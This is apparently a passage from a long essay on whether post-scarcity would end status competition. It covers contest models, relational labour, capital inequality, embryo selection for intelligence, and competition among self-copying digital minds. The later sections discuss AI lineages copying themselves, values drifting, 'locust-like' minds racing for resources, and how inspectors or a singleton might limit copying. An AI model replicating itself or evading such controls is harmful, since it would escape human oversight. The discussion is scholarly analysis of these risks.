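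Luck also affects how much rivals spend. In Tullock's basic model, someone who spends less still wins fairly often. If the chance of winning a prize worth 100 depends on the square of each rival's spending, two equals spend 50 each and on average gain nothing. If it depends on the square root, they spend only 12.5 each. Trammell makes a similar distinction between lawsuits and wars. Once both sides in a lawsuit have good enough lawyers, the evidence may decide the case, and more lawyers would be useless. In a war between very large forces, luck might hardly matter and the side that spent most might almost always win, so neither would dare to stop spending. Greater intelligence could make spending matter more or less to who wins.

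The model also ignores what else the rivals could do instead of competing. Ten equal rivals gain only 1 each, so anyone with a hobby worth 5 would do better to leave. Once six have left, the remaining four gain 6.25 each, which is more than the hobby is worth, so they have reason to stay. Rivals who could agree in advance to divide the prize, and trust each other to keep the agreement, would not need to spend anything.

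### Would people still pay for each other?

Some things can be scarce without people competing for them. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, expects that if machines could make almost everything cheaply, people would spend more on what he calls the *relational sector*. In this sector, part of the value of a product or service is that a human provides it. He includes artists, teachers, nurses, therapists and guides.

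Imas starts from agriculture. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the rest of their money on other things. Imas thinks the same will happen with whatever AI makes cheap. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He is also encouraged by Starbucks, which could have automated its shops further but, as Fortune (2026) reports, is hiring more baristas instead.

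Imas also describes an experiment with Kristóf Madarász in which people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, could not have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. In another experiment, which he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. A print made by a human gained 44 per cent in value when it was the only copy rather than one of many, while a print made by AI gained only 21 per cent.

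These findings suggest that people will keep wanting things machines cannot supply, but not all of the findings support optimism about the future. Everyone can have a nurse who remembers their name, but only some people can own the sole copy of a print, and if an owner enjoys it partly because others go without, the pleasure comes at the others' expense. Imas puts both in the relational sector, although they have nearly opposite implications for the dispute about paradise. His figures do not show how spending would divide between them.

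Trammell doubts that either will dominate. He begins with a model that favours Imas, in which a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and humans only 1. But suppose L stays at 1 while machine goods multiply, and prices reflect how much people value a little more of each thing. When K is 1, people spend about 9 per cent of their money on human services. When K is 5, they spend 52 per cent, and when K is 10, they spend 99 per cent. They have so many machine goods that another one is worth almost nothing.

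Trammell thinks this reasoning fails because it assumes that nobody invents anything new. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used it to predict that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and today arts, entertainment and recreation make up about 1.1 per cent of the American economy. Only Coca-Cola can sell its original drink, but that drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth now because other companies kept inventing new drinks.

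He adds that enjoying human company takes time. Someone at a concert cannot spend that evening on anything else, so if machines provide much better evenings, many people might refuse even a free concert ticket. That seems plausible for concerts but less so for friendship or care at the end of life, where people may not regard any machine-made experience as better.

When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed both economists together, Imas said singers and dancers were the wrong comparison. He suggested that a machine might do nearly all of a doctor's tasks while patients still paid extra for a human to deliver the diagnosis and support them. But he also said economists lack the data to tell which jobs are like this. They would have to ask how much more people would pay to keep a human in each job.

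Imas and Trammell disagree less than they first appear to. Imas accepts that workers may receive a smaller share of all income, though he expects it to remain substantial. Trammell, like Restrepo, expects it to approach zero eventually. Both cite Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods, as Imas would expect. But Hubmer also found that labour's share has fallen, because people have kept finding new uses for machines. Whether the fall continues depends largely on whether customers will eventually leave human workers for something new, as they do a well-loved brand, or see them as irreplaceable, as people see their own mothers.

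### Capital without labour

If Trammell is right about labour's share, what people own will matter more than what they can do. He and Patel explored the consequences in an earlier essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) examines their claim that a global progressive tax on capital would then be "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme".

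At present, a rich person who wants a theorem proved has to find a good mathematician and persuade her to work on it, when she may prefer another problem. Because talented people are scarce and can refuse, those without money can bargain with those who have it. If an AI can prove the theorem, the rich person can rent more computers instead, and the mathematician loses her best means of getting ahead. Starting wealth would then do much more to determine later wealth.

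Differences in saving could widen the wealth gap. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes that earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends half the returns on concerts, dinners and other people's company. After a century, the saver is about a hundred times as rich. Trammell therefore expects wealth to concentrate among people who always want more capital. Even if nearly everyone preferred human services, most of the money would belong to people who did not. In the interview, Imas replied that if capital became so plentiful that its returns fell, the rich would have less reason to save and would spend more.

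This inequality would also change the contests. If two people are equally clever, but a pound is worth only a ninth as much to one of them, Tullock's model treats that person as nine times as able. The contest becomes less wasteful, and the richer person wins nine times in ten. So people might avoid the waste of a contest between equals only because most of them would have little chance of winning.

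In a post-scarcity world the losers would not go hungry, but they would have less of whatever stays scarce, including political influence. Governments could change this by taxing capital or giving everyone a share of it. Imas prefers shares to government cheques, because people who live on cheques depend on whoever is in power. But a government can also confiscate shares, and people whose labour nobody needs could not deter it by threatening to strike.

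### One ranking or many

Status is zero-sum within a single ranking, where one person can rise only if another falls. But the total satisfaction people get from status need not be fixed, because they can care about different rankings. For example, a mediocre runner may be the best baker in the village.

In the contest model, splitting one contest into several smaller ones can leave people much better off. Ten equals competing for one prize of 100 spend 90 in total, for a net gain of 10. If they split into five pairs, each competing for a prize of 20, they spend 50 and gain 50. If each winner values the smaller contest's prize as much as the original, the five prizes are worth 500 and the ten people spend 250, for a net gain of 250. If everyone finds a field of their own, nobody has to spend anything, though coming first may not be worth much without competitors.

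In *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025), Vlad Tarko argues that markets tend to produce this sort of division. He accepts that status contests become more prominent as societies grow richer. But in his model, markets split the worst contests into competing hierarchies and turn some damaging contests into more beneficial ones. He argues that governments often prop up a single hierarchy instead. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns makes a related point about "Nosedive", a television drama in which people rate one another. Everyone in it is trying to climb the same ranking, which she suggests need not happen in a world where human presence is the scarce good.

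Tarko's result is theoretical, so it shows how markets could multiply rankings but not how often they do. There is plenty of everyday evidence that people care about small rankings, such as those at vegetable shows. It is harder to tell whether people then care less about the large ones. A champion leek grower may still mind that her brother has a bigger house. People also rank the rankings, and most would be more impressed by a tennis champion than by a tiddlywinks champion.

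The evidence on the other side is also mixed. Donald Hirsch observed that well-off two-income couples in London often do not feel privileged, because they compete with similar couples for houses and road space. He also noted that between 1968 and 1995 the richest fifth of British families more than doubled their real spending on toys, while the poorest fifth barely increased theirs. Parents may have been trying to keep up with other parents, or they may have had more money and liked giving presents. The exclusion experiments are better evidence because Imas and Madarász left the product unchanged and varied only whether others could have it. They also challenge the many-rankings reply, because if people enjoy having what others lack even when nobody is watching, a ranking of their own may not remove that desire. But an experiment with a single product cannot show how much this matters over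 a lifetime.

Total satisfaction can vary even within one ranking, because some people care about status more than others. In Xiao's model, a seller offers different levels of status to buyers who differ in how much they care about it. Roughly, buyers as a group do best with a single level that everyone gets, unless a few of them care enormously more than the rest. In that case they do best with many levels, even after counting what they pay. A society could therefore change how much unhappiness rank causes by changing the number of ranks.

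Culture seems to matter too. Hirsch's son Philip, a geographer who worked for many years in rural Southeast Asia, thinks that competition for education may have a longer history there than in Europe or North America, even though the region grew rich later. He also suspects that advertising creates some of the desires it serves. If he is right, the strength of status rivalry depends on more than wealth, and a very rich society might have less of it than ours. Such a society could have thousands of clubs for people to excel in, but everyone would still share a government, and people who lost an argument about a law could not escape that law by joining another club.

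## Are people better off when everyone becomes cleverer?

Someone who became cleverer might win more arguments about laws, get a better job and afford a house on the headland. These advantages would shrink if everyone else became just as clever. But cleverness also helps people do things that don't depend on outdoing anyone, such as repairing a boiler or enjoying a difficult poem, and clever people occasionally make discoveries that help everybody. How much people would gain by becoming cleverer together depends on how large these benefits are compared with the advantage over rivals.

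### Would people rather be clever or cleverer than others?

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked people whether they would rather have more of something than others have, or twice that amount when others have even more. For income, the choice might be between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. Doubling makes little sense for intelligence, but a similar choice would be between an IQ of 110 when others average 90 and an IQ of 130 when others average 150.

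Solnick and Hemenway gave their twelve questions to 257 students, teachers and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health. According to Harvard Magazine, 48 per cent preferred the lower income that put them ahead of others. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a summary of such surveys, adds that intelligence and physical attractiveness were among the things people most wanted to have more of than others, while holidays came last. In a second survey, from 2005, Solnick and Hemenway found that people cared relatively little about their rank in health and safety. These results are encouraging for the hopeful side, since health, safety and free time are much of what it expects from the end of physical hardship.

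The answers about intelligence look worse for the hopeful side than they are. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

own IQ + k × (own IQ − others' average IQ),

where k measures how much they care about being ahead. The first world gives them 110 + 20k and the second 130 − 20k, so they choose the first if k is more than one half. Now suppose they live in the first world and everyone gains 20 points. The gap stays the same, and their satisfaction rises by 20 whatever k is. Only someone who cared about nothing except the gap would gain nothing. The survey cannot separate the two kinds of people, because its second world always moves them from the top to the bottom. When everyone becomes cleverer together, people keep their places.

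Respondents may also have had practical worries. If most people had an IQ of 150, they might design jobs and tax forms that baffled someone with 130. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that answers to such surveys depend on how researchers construct them, and that people's actual choices show they want real income rather than rank. Migration seems to fit this, since many people leave a country where they are fairly well off by local standards for a richer one where they start near the bottom. But they may compare themselves with the friends they left behind, or expect their children to move up.

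### Are clever people happier?

*Does Intelligence Boost Happiness?* (Veenhoven and Choi, 2012) reviewed 23 studies of 15,827 people in ten countries and found practically no link between intelligence and happiness. If cleverness were mainly a way of beating others to the best places, clever people should be happier than their neighbours. Six studies tested people's intelligence and asked about their happiness years later. Four found no difference, one found that people with better verbal ability were happier, and one found that managers who had scored well in their twenties were less happy in their forties. Among exceptionally gifted American schoolchildren, those with an IQ above 180 grew up no happier than those above 140.

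People who think they are intelligent do report being happier. That may be only because cheerful people think well of themselves.

Veenhoven and Choi think intelligence probably matters, since it predicts success at work and better health, but they suspect that something offsets its rewards. Clever people may expect more from life, or may have spent time studying that they could have spent with friends. Veenhoven and Choi mention Japan and South Korea, where children often have to take extra classes after school to keep up. If they are right, competing to become clever could use up much of the benefit of being clever.

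Later work finds somewhat more benefit from intelligence. Scientific American's *Can Intelligence Buy You Happiness?* describes a study in which people with higher IQs were more content, mainly because they had more money and higher status. The British Psychological Society reports an analysis of 38 studies, with nearly 30,000 participants, in which cleverer people tended to have more complex and better-paid jobs, and so more satisfying ones. But among people whose jobs were equally complex and well paid, the cleverer ones were less satisfied, perhaps because they were bored. The value of money and status depends partly on having more than other people, so these gains might not last if everyone became cleverer. The gains from more interesting work might last, as long as there is enough of it.

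None of this research can detect a benefit that clever people share with everyone else. For example, an engineer who designs a safer bridge protects everyone who crosses it, whatever their test scores. An IQ is also a kind of rank. Test publishers set the average at 100 and reset it when people improve, so if everybody became twice as good at solving problems, the average IQ would still be 100.

### Are clever countries happier?

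Veenhoven and Choi looked for shared benefits by comparing average IQ with average happiness in 143 countries. They measured the link with a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

| Countries compared | Correlation between average IQ and happiness |
|---|---|
| All 143 | 0.60 |
| All, allowing for income | 0.35 |
| All, allowing also for effective government and the rule of law | 0.27 |
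| Poor countries only | 0.52 |
| Rich countries only | 0.17 |
| African countries only | 0.06 |

One paper concludes that "smartness of all pays more than being smarter than others". It argues that a modern society needs many people who can handle abstract problems, and that modern societies are happier.

This is close to what the hopeful side needs, but the evidence for it is weak. A country that feeds its children properly will probably have both higher test scores and happier people, even if the scores do nothing for happiness. Income may also raise scores, so researchers have to allow for it, as Veenhoven and Choi did. But high scores may in turn raise income, in which case allowing for it hides part of the benefit they are looking for. So neither 0.60 nor 0.27 measures what intelligence does for a country.

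The test scores are also unreliable. The psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who compiled them, had test results for only 113 of their 192 countries and estimated the other 79 from similar or neighbouring countries. Some of their samples were small or unusual. They put the average in sub-Saharan Africa below 70, but a later review by the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues put it at about 82. The lowest national average in the happiness study is 59. In Britain a score like that would suggest an intellectual disability, yet people in such countries run farms, trade in several languages and raise families. The tests there must partly measure schooling and familiarity with tests. Veenhoven and Choi say that a cluster of mainly African countries produces much of their overall correlation, so it depends heavily on the least reliable scores.

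### What a century of rising scores brought

Many countries have already had something like a general rise in intelligence, without planning it. Over the twentieth century, performance on IQ tests in rich countries typically improved by about three points a decade. Researchers call this the Flynn effect, after the New Zealand political scientist James Flynn. By today's standards, the average person in 1900 would have scored about 70.

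Flynn did not believe that most people's great-grandparents had been intellectually disabled. He also noticed that young Dutch men scored about 20 IQ points higher in 1982 than in 1952. If the whole range of ability had moved up by that much, about fifty times as many people would have had IQs above 150, but nobody had noticed such an increase in Dutch geniuses.

The largest gains were on abstract puzzles, while vocabulary and arithmetic improved much less. Flynn came to think that schools and modern jobs had taught people to classify things and reason about imaginary cases. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas a child today would say that both are mammals. That habit is useful for studying biology or writing software, so the gains had some value, but they were probably much smaller than the scores suggest.

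Higher test scores did not bring an obvious rise in happiness. About three in ten Americans called themselves very happy in both the early 1970s and the 2010s. Americans also became much richer in those decades, so either more money and better scores did little for happiness or something else cancelled their effect. People also continued to compete for places at famous universities.

The Flynn effect shows that test scores can rise a great deal without life changing to match, so higher scores do not prove greater ability. For the same reason, the disappointing results do not show what would happen if people actually became far better at solving problems.

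### Discovery or an arms race?

Philosophers debating human enhancement often begin with height. Taller men tend to earn more, so parents might want a taller son. But if every boy grew ten centimetres taller, none would gain an advantage over the others, and they would all need more food and longer beds. Some parents already pay for growth hormone, which American doctors have been able to prescribe to healthy but very short children since 2003. These children may need years of injections to gain a few centimetres.

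Bostrom, his former Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Allen Buchanan argue that intelligence is different because cleverer people make discoveries that benefit others. Bostrom imagined a safe drug that improved thinking by just 1 per cent. Nobody who took it would notice much, but if all of the world's ten million scientists took it, it would help research about as much as adding 100,000 scientists. Buchanan compares enhancement to literacy, which is worth more when others can read too, because there are more letters and books.

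Critics fear an arms race among parents. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that companies selling embryo tests press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. The physicist Steve Hsu, who co-founded one such company, has imagined offering parents a child three times as likely to get into MIT, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. He could not offer every parent that advantage unless MIT admitted three times as many students.

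Both sides can be right about the benefits they describe, so the answer depends on the relative size of those benefits. Suppose an enhancement costs each family 10. It may bring three benefits: a gain for the child that harms nobody, a gain from outranking other children, and discoveries that help other people. A family that pays alone gets the first two. If every family pays, the gains in rank cancel out, but everyone shares the discoveries. The figures below are invented.

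| Enhancement | Harmless gain | Gain in rank | Benefit to others | Net gain if one family pays | Net gain per family if all pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 | −10 |
| Intelligence, as critics see it | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Intelligence, as Bostrom sees it | 4 | 3 | 8 | −3 | 2 |

In the critics' case, every family pays for enhancement and ends up worse off. A family would not gain by refusing while the others paid, because it would save 10 but give up benefits worth 12. As in the contest model, the waste arises because the prize goes to whoever is ahead. In Bostrom's case, parents would buy too little enhancement, so a government would have good reason to subsidise it, as governments do with schools.

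Nobody has measured these quantities for enhanced people. They probably vary with how people use their intelligence. A better chemist may find a new antibiotic, while a better high-frequency trader may mostly take money from other traders. Cleverer people could also be better at fraud, so the benefit to others might be negative. Veenhoven and Choi suggest that intelligent populations may settle disputes more peacefully, which would be another shared benefit, but they lacked the data to test this.

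### Buying a cleverer child

Parents can now pay for a service that may provide a small enhancement of this kind. Couples who have IVF often have several embryos. A company reads each embryo's DNA, adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants, and gives the embryo a *polygenic score* for each trait. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, without any gene editing.

Estimates of how much embryo selection can raise IQ have varied. In 2016–17, the writer Gwern calculated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most 9 points. In 2019, a study in *Cell* estimated that the methods of the time would add about 3. The company Herasight entered the market in 2025 with a score supposedly worth 6 to 9 points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

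In September 2026, Nucleus Genomics announced a score that it said could "optimize" embryos for 14 points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have picked an average embryo gain half of that, about 7 points. With five viable embryos, about the number a typical IVF cycle produces, they gain about 5.

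The score also leaves a great deal to chance. It accounts for about 19 per cent of the differences in ability between siblings, after Nucleus adjusts for the test's imperfections. If that is right, and siblings' IQs vary by the usual amount, the child from the top embryo would outscore the child from another of the ten, picked at random, about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. Nucleus predicts height much better, at 43 per cent according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), but height would do the least good if everyone had more of it.

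Even the 19 per cent is the company's own figure. It tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British medical study, using results from a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Using siblings was sensible because polygenic scores, as Live Science points out, partly reflect where people live and how well off they are, and siblings usually share both. But the scores work less well for people of other ancestries, and no child whose parents used the new score is old enough to take an IQ test.

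The American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately pick the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic embryo screening. WYSU (2026) reports that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics also considers the scores unreliable. A gain of a few points seems plausible for couples of European ancestry with several embryos, but 7 points is best treated as an optimistic estimate.

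Few people can buy embryo selection. Nucleus charged $5,999 for its first embryo service in 2025, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. IVF itself usually costs more than that. Live Science reports that Britain, Germany and France ban this kind of selection, though with loopholes, while the United States has no rules against it.

Gaining 7 points would help an individual child, moving them from 500th out of 1,000 to about 320th. But only about one American baby in forty comes from IVF. If every one of them gained 7 points, the average for all babies born that year would rise by less than 0.2 points, which is less than the Flynn effect used to add in a year. At present, embryo selection offers a few families a better place in the ranking but does almost nothing for everyone else.

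If universal embryo selection raised everyone's IQ by 7 points, and the gain reflected real ability, about four times as many people would be above 145, and some of them might make important discoveries. Futurists hope to grow eggs in the laboratory, which would give parents far more embryos to choose from, but the gains would level off. By Nucleus's figures, the best of a hundred embryos would be about 12 points above average, and the best of a thousand about 15.

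Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced the new score with the words "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." But embryo selection is much slower than AI progress. A child conceived in 2026 would start a research career around 2050. If machines were making most discoveries by then, a slightly cleverer scientist would add little to other people's lives, and the best argument for treating intelligence differently from height would be much weaker. People could still enjoy understanding a proof, and parents could still want their child to understand it before other children did.

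## Would competition between advanced minds ever end?

Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* that minds running on computers would probably go on competing however good their technology became. Such a mind could copy itself in an afternoon, and every copy could do the same, whereas choosing an embryo gives parents one slightly cleverer child who takes twenty years to grow up.

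Schwitzgebel was responding to *Deep Utopia*, in which Bostrom calls a world "plastic" if people can reshape it almost at will. Bostrom makes exceptions for positional goods and for control over other people. Schwitzgebel thinks these exceptions matter much more than Bostrom supposes, for reasons based on evolutionary theory.

### From copying to competition

His argument has six steps.

1. Evolution happens wherever individuals reproduce at different rates and pass on traits that affect how well they reproduce.
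2. An AI system that could copy itself, and give its copies a stable design, would start a lineage of this kind.
3. If copies appear faster than they disappear, their number grows exponentially.
4. The resources they can reach are finite, even if they spread at nearly the speed of light and use nearly all the energy they find.
5. So advanced minds will compete for resources, including minds that have no interest in reproducing.
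6. A world without such competition is unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage is enough to start it again.

A superintelligence in this world that wants to turn a mountain into candy must deal with ten thousand others that have different plans for the mountain. Schwitzgebel doesn't predict that they will fight. Cooperative creatures often leave more descendants than selfish ones, and he suggests that superintelligences might choose partners for their artistic taste or benevolence, or work together on vast and beautiful projects. But they would still have to strive for what they wanted, so they would not be bored.

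The first step is ordinary biology, and it doesn't require anyone to want offspring, since a program that copies itself just to get more work done also has descendants. The step from copying to competition is less certain. A million copies that all want to prove the same theorem have little to fight over. They become rivals if each wants something for itself, or if their aims drift apart. A hermit with no wish to reproduce need not fight anyone for a mountain if he legally owns it and somebody enforces the law. Schwitzgebel offers the last step, about instability, only as a guess, and most of the disagreement is about whether he is right.

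### Why a growing sphere fills up

In *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on multipolar worlds, one reader suggests that people could avoid shortages by spreading through the universe faster than they multiply. Another replies that the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially.

Suppose a population grows by 1 per cent a year. After 10,000 years it has multiplied by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Suppose also that the settlers spread out at the speed of light, so after t years they fill a sphere with a radius of t light years. This table starts at t = 100.

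| Year | Population, compared with year 100 | Volume, compared with year 100 | Room per person, compared with year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 | 7.3 | 27 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 7,700 | 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 160 million | 8,000 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10⁴² | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻³⁷ |

At first, there is more room for everyone. But a volume proportional to t³ grows at a yearly rate of 3/t, which falls to 1 per cent in year 300. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, each person has less room every year from then on. Slower population growth of a hundredth of a per cent a year would only delay this decline until year 30,000.

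Smaller or more efficient minds would not help for long either. Ten billion people growing at 1 per cent a year would become about 10⁵³ people after 10,000 years. Their bodies would contain some 10⁸¹ atoms, more than the usual estimate for the observable universe. If engineers cut the resources each mind needs to a thousandth, population growth would use up the saving in about 700 years.

So the growth has to stop, but the arithmetic does not determine how. It might stop because minds choose to have no more than one successor each, in which case they could all stay rich, or because new minds can no longer afford to exist.

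### Hanson's dream time

The economist Robin Hanson expects voluntary restraint to fail. In *This is the Dream Time*, he accepts that people in richer nations have fewer children, but points to groups that grow much faster, such as the Hutterites, a Christian farming community in North America. If one person in a thousand belonged to such a group, and it doubled every century while everyone else's numbers stayed the same, it would make up about half the population after ten centuries. After twenty, it would outnumber everyone else by about a thousand to one.

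Hanson argues that income could not keep pace with population for ever. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, but our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. He concludes that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence unless strong central controls prevent it. He calls the present a "dream time", a name borrowed from Aboriginal Australian tradition. During this brief period, income grows faster than population, and people are rich enough to act on wild beliefs and still survive, and to spend money on things other than descendants.

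The argument depends on children inheriting the wish for a large family. A group that doubles every century grows by about 19 per cent in each 25-year generation. If one child in six left and had a family of ordinary size, the group would stop growing. Those who stayed might be the most attached to its way of life, so later generations might leave less often, but no one can be sure that this would hold for a thousand years. There is less doubt with software, because an exact copy of a program has the same tendency to copy itself.

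Hanson has written a book about what he calls the age of em. An *em*, short for emulation, is a computer copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave like the original. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said that factories could make ems far faster than people can have children, and that the growing population would drive wages down to near subsistence.

Suppose an em costs £10,000 a year to run, mostly for hardware, electricity and cooling, and earns £50,000. Anyone who adds another em makes £40,000 a year, so people keep adding them. As more ems look for work, wages fall until an em earns only about £10,000. An em that holds out for £12,000 loses its job to a copy that will work for less. The owners of whatever is still scarce, such as land and energy, collect most of the gains.

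Humans could be among those owners. Writing for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan reports that he and Hanson nearly agree that humans may go on living well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earn only enough to subsist. In *Good News About Subsistence*, Caplan accepts Hanson's argument for flesh-and-blood lives but not for vivid simulations. This future could be close to paradise for every human while nearly every mind spends its life working hard, so judging it requires deciding whether ems matter.

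Hanson thinks our descendants at subsistence will be "basically happy". An em at subsistence would not be hungry, cold or ill. A palace in virtual reality costs little more than a hut, so ems could live in beautiful places and enjoy their leisure, though they would work for at least half their waking hours. Employers would mostly copy the people best suited to the work, perhaps a thousand originals in all. Most ems would therefore be very able people who love their jobs and remember agreeing to be copied.

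Even if ems like their work only because nobody copies the ones who don't, that would not make their enjoyment false. A conservatory selects students who love playing the piano, and they really do love it. But the ems' happiness would last only while it was profitable, because employers would copy anxious ems instead if those got more done.

### What competition might remove

Bostrom had described this danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, minds that run on computers hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs, because the programs do each task more cheaply. Eventually the economy is thriving but nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds that only work outcompete those that spend part of their time on love, jokes, games and art.

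People may have evolved some habits, such as making art and singing, because they impress partners and allies, and Bostrom thought that advanced minds might find ways to prove their worth that take less effort. A reader of *Superintelligence 17* takes him to mean that an audit could replace much of art, and asks why men don't already woo women with an app from an accounting firm. Many people also sing when nobody is listening, but singing takes time that a rival could use to work.

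Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, which could tax or restrict the minds that threatened to crowd out the rest. He thought even a moral code could serve as one, if everyone followed it and helped enforce it. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, adds that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve.

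### Can good values copy a winning strategy?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the same worry in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), where he separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is that competition can leave all the rivals worse off, as when two powers race to colonise space and burn resources that both would rather keep. Both would gain from an agreement to slow down, if they could make one that held. The second is that good values might lose to other values even when there is no such waste to avoid, and then the winner has no reason to make an agreement.

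One reply to this second worry is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, a term Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose one mind wants to fill the universe with happiness and another wants to fill it with paperclips. The first can copy everything the second does to gain resources, and they differ only in what they finally make with them. If this is right, a patient mind can compete equally well whatever it wants, and evolution no longer determines which values survive.

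Carlsmith's main counterexample is a mind with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A mind that wanted to use the galaxy could copy this strategy only by destroying what it came for. If the locusts travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light and everyone else at 98 per cent, the locusts will reach a star a thousand light years away about ten years before the others.

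Postponing enjoyment also makes sense only if the competition eventually ends. Someone who saves for forty years can retire and enjoy the money, but a mind that plans to enjoy itself later may never get the chance if a rival attacks anyone who stops investing. Minds could do better if they can eventually claim all the territory within reach and defend it with few resources, because they can then stop competing without losing what they have.

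A reader of Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and concludes that ignoring the locusts would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The 20 per cent figure seems too low, because if the locusts reached most of the stars first, strong defences would stop their rivals from taking those stars. The reader does list a race to launch probes as a separate serious danger. Carlsmith is surprised at how confidently people talk about war in space.

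Good minds may also be handicapped if they refuse to lie or exploit anyone, want to protect fragile human beings, or stop to reflect when others press on. Patience also depends on whether software can keep its aims unchanged. A computer can store a goal exactly, and one program might inspect another before trusting it. People can do neither, and they die, so each generation has to persuade the next. But a mind that keeps redesigning itself must check that every new version still wants the same things, which is another handicap because a mind that doesn't care can skip the check.

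Suppose a careless lineage doubles every ten days, and a careful one needs an eleventh day for checking. After 330 days the careless lineage has doubled 33 times and the careful one 30 times, so there are eight times as many careless minds as careful ones. But checking catches mistakes, and a lineage that never checked might wreck itself, so the most successful lineages might be moderately careful. Even with moderate care, values change over a long enough time. Countries have lost control of colonies that later spread the parent country's language and laws across a continent, and a mind that cared only about having influential descendants might count a similar outcome as a success.

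Carlsmith admits that his case is slightly rigged, since he can pick whichever rival would do best against good values, and such a rival may never exist. Competitiveness also depends on the environment, as a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. And a world full of locusts might have some value. The locusts would need great intelligence to build their spaceships, so they might be conscious if consciousness comes with intelligence. They might also cooperate with one another, as Schwitzgebel hopes, though Carlsmith doubts that this would make them kind to anyone too weak to be useful. He suggests judging such a world roughly as we judge wild nature, which some people find magnificent and others horrifying.

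### Could anyone limit the copying?

The argument from selection would fail if a strong enough authority controlled who could create new minds. A reader of *This is the Dream Time* expects this to happen, arguing that rulers will restrict reproduction wherever it becomes a problem, particularly for themselves.

The rules about money would matter as much as any ban. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom thinks a population of copied minds will probably grow to the limit of its resources if every new mind receives a share from a common pool, and that people could avoid this by making parents pay for their copies. Suppose a thousand minds share an income of £1 million equally, so each gets £1,000. If one copies itself and the copy has an equal claim, the pair gets about £1,998 and the other 999 minds lose about £1 each. If the parent has to provide for the copy, the pair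 must live on £1,000 and nobody else loses anything.

Even if parents have to pay, some could still create many impoverished copies. A government could prevent that by requiring parents to give each new mind at least £500, which would keep a population of a thousand minds with a fixed income from growing beyond two thousand. It would also need to rethink elections. Another reader in the group notes that many people believe everyone should have a vote, almost everyone should be free to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election. It would be hard to keep all three principles if a rich mind could make a million copies of itself the night before an election.

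Enforcement looks possible on a single planet, because every copy needs a computer and large data centres are difficult to hide. Inspectors would have to act quickly, since a program that doubled every day would have about a thousand copies after ten days and a billion after thirty, provided it could find enough computers. If they noticed it in the first week, it would be fairly easy to stop, so Schwitzgebel's fear that a single outlaw lineage would set the whole world racing again need not come true.

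Inspectors would have a much harder task in space. If a probe left at 99 per cent of the speed of light and inspectors followed a year later at 99.99 per cent, they would take a hundred years to catch it. If they could only match its speed, they would never catch it. Any restriction on copying would therefore also have to cover launches, or guards would have to be waiting at the probe's destination.

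### Is a singleton worse than competition?

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least to keep minds with locust-like values from becoming powerful. But this restraint frightens him, because an authority might have to forbid people to create certain kinds of minds, and limit reproduction, settlement, military power and even new technology. He compares the authority to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy warned that they would overthrow him. It could become a tyranny, or it could behave like an old guild, protecting its members and preventing anyone from trying anything new.

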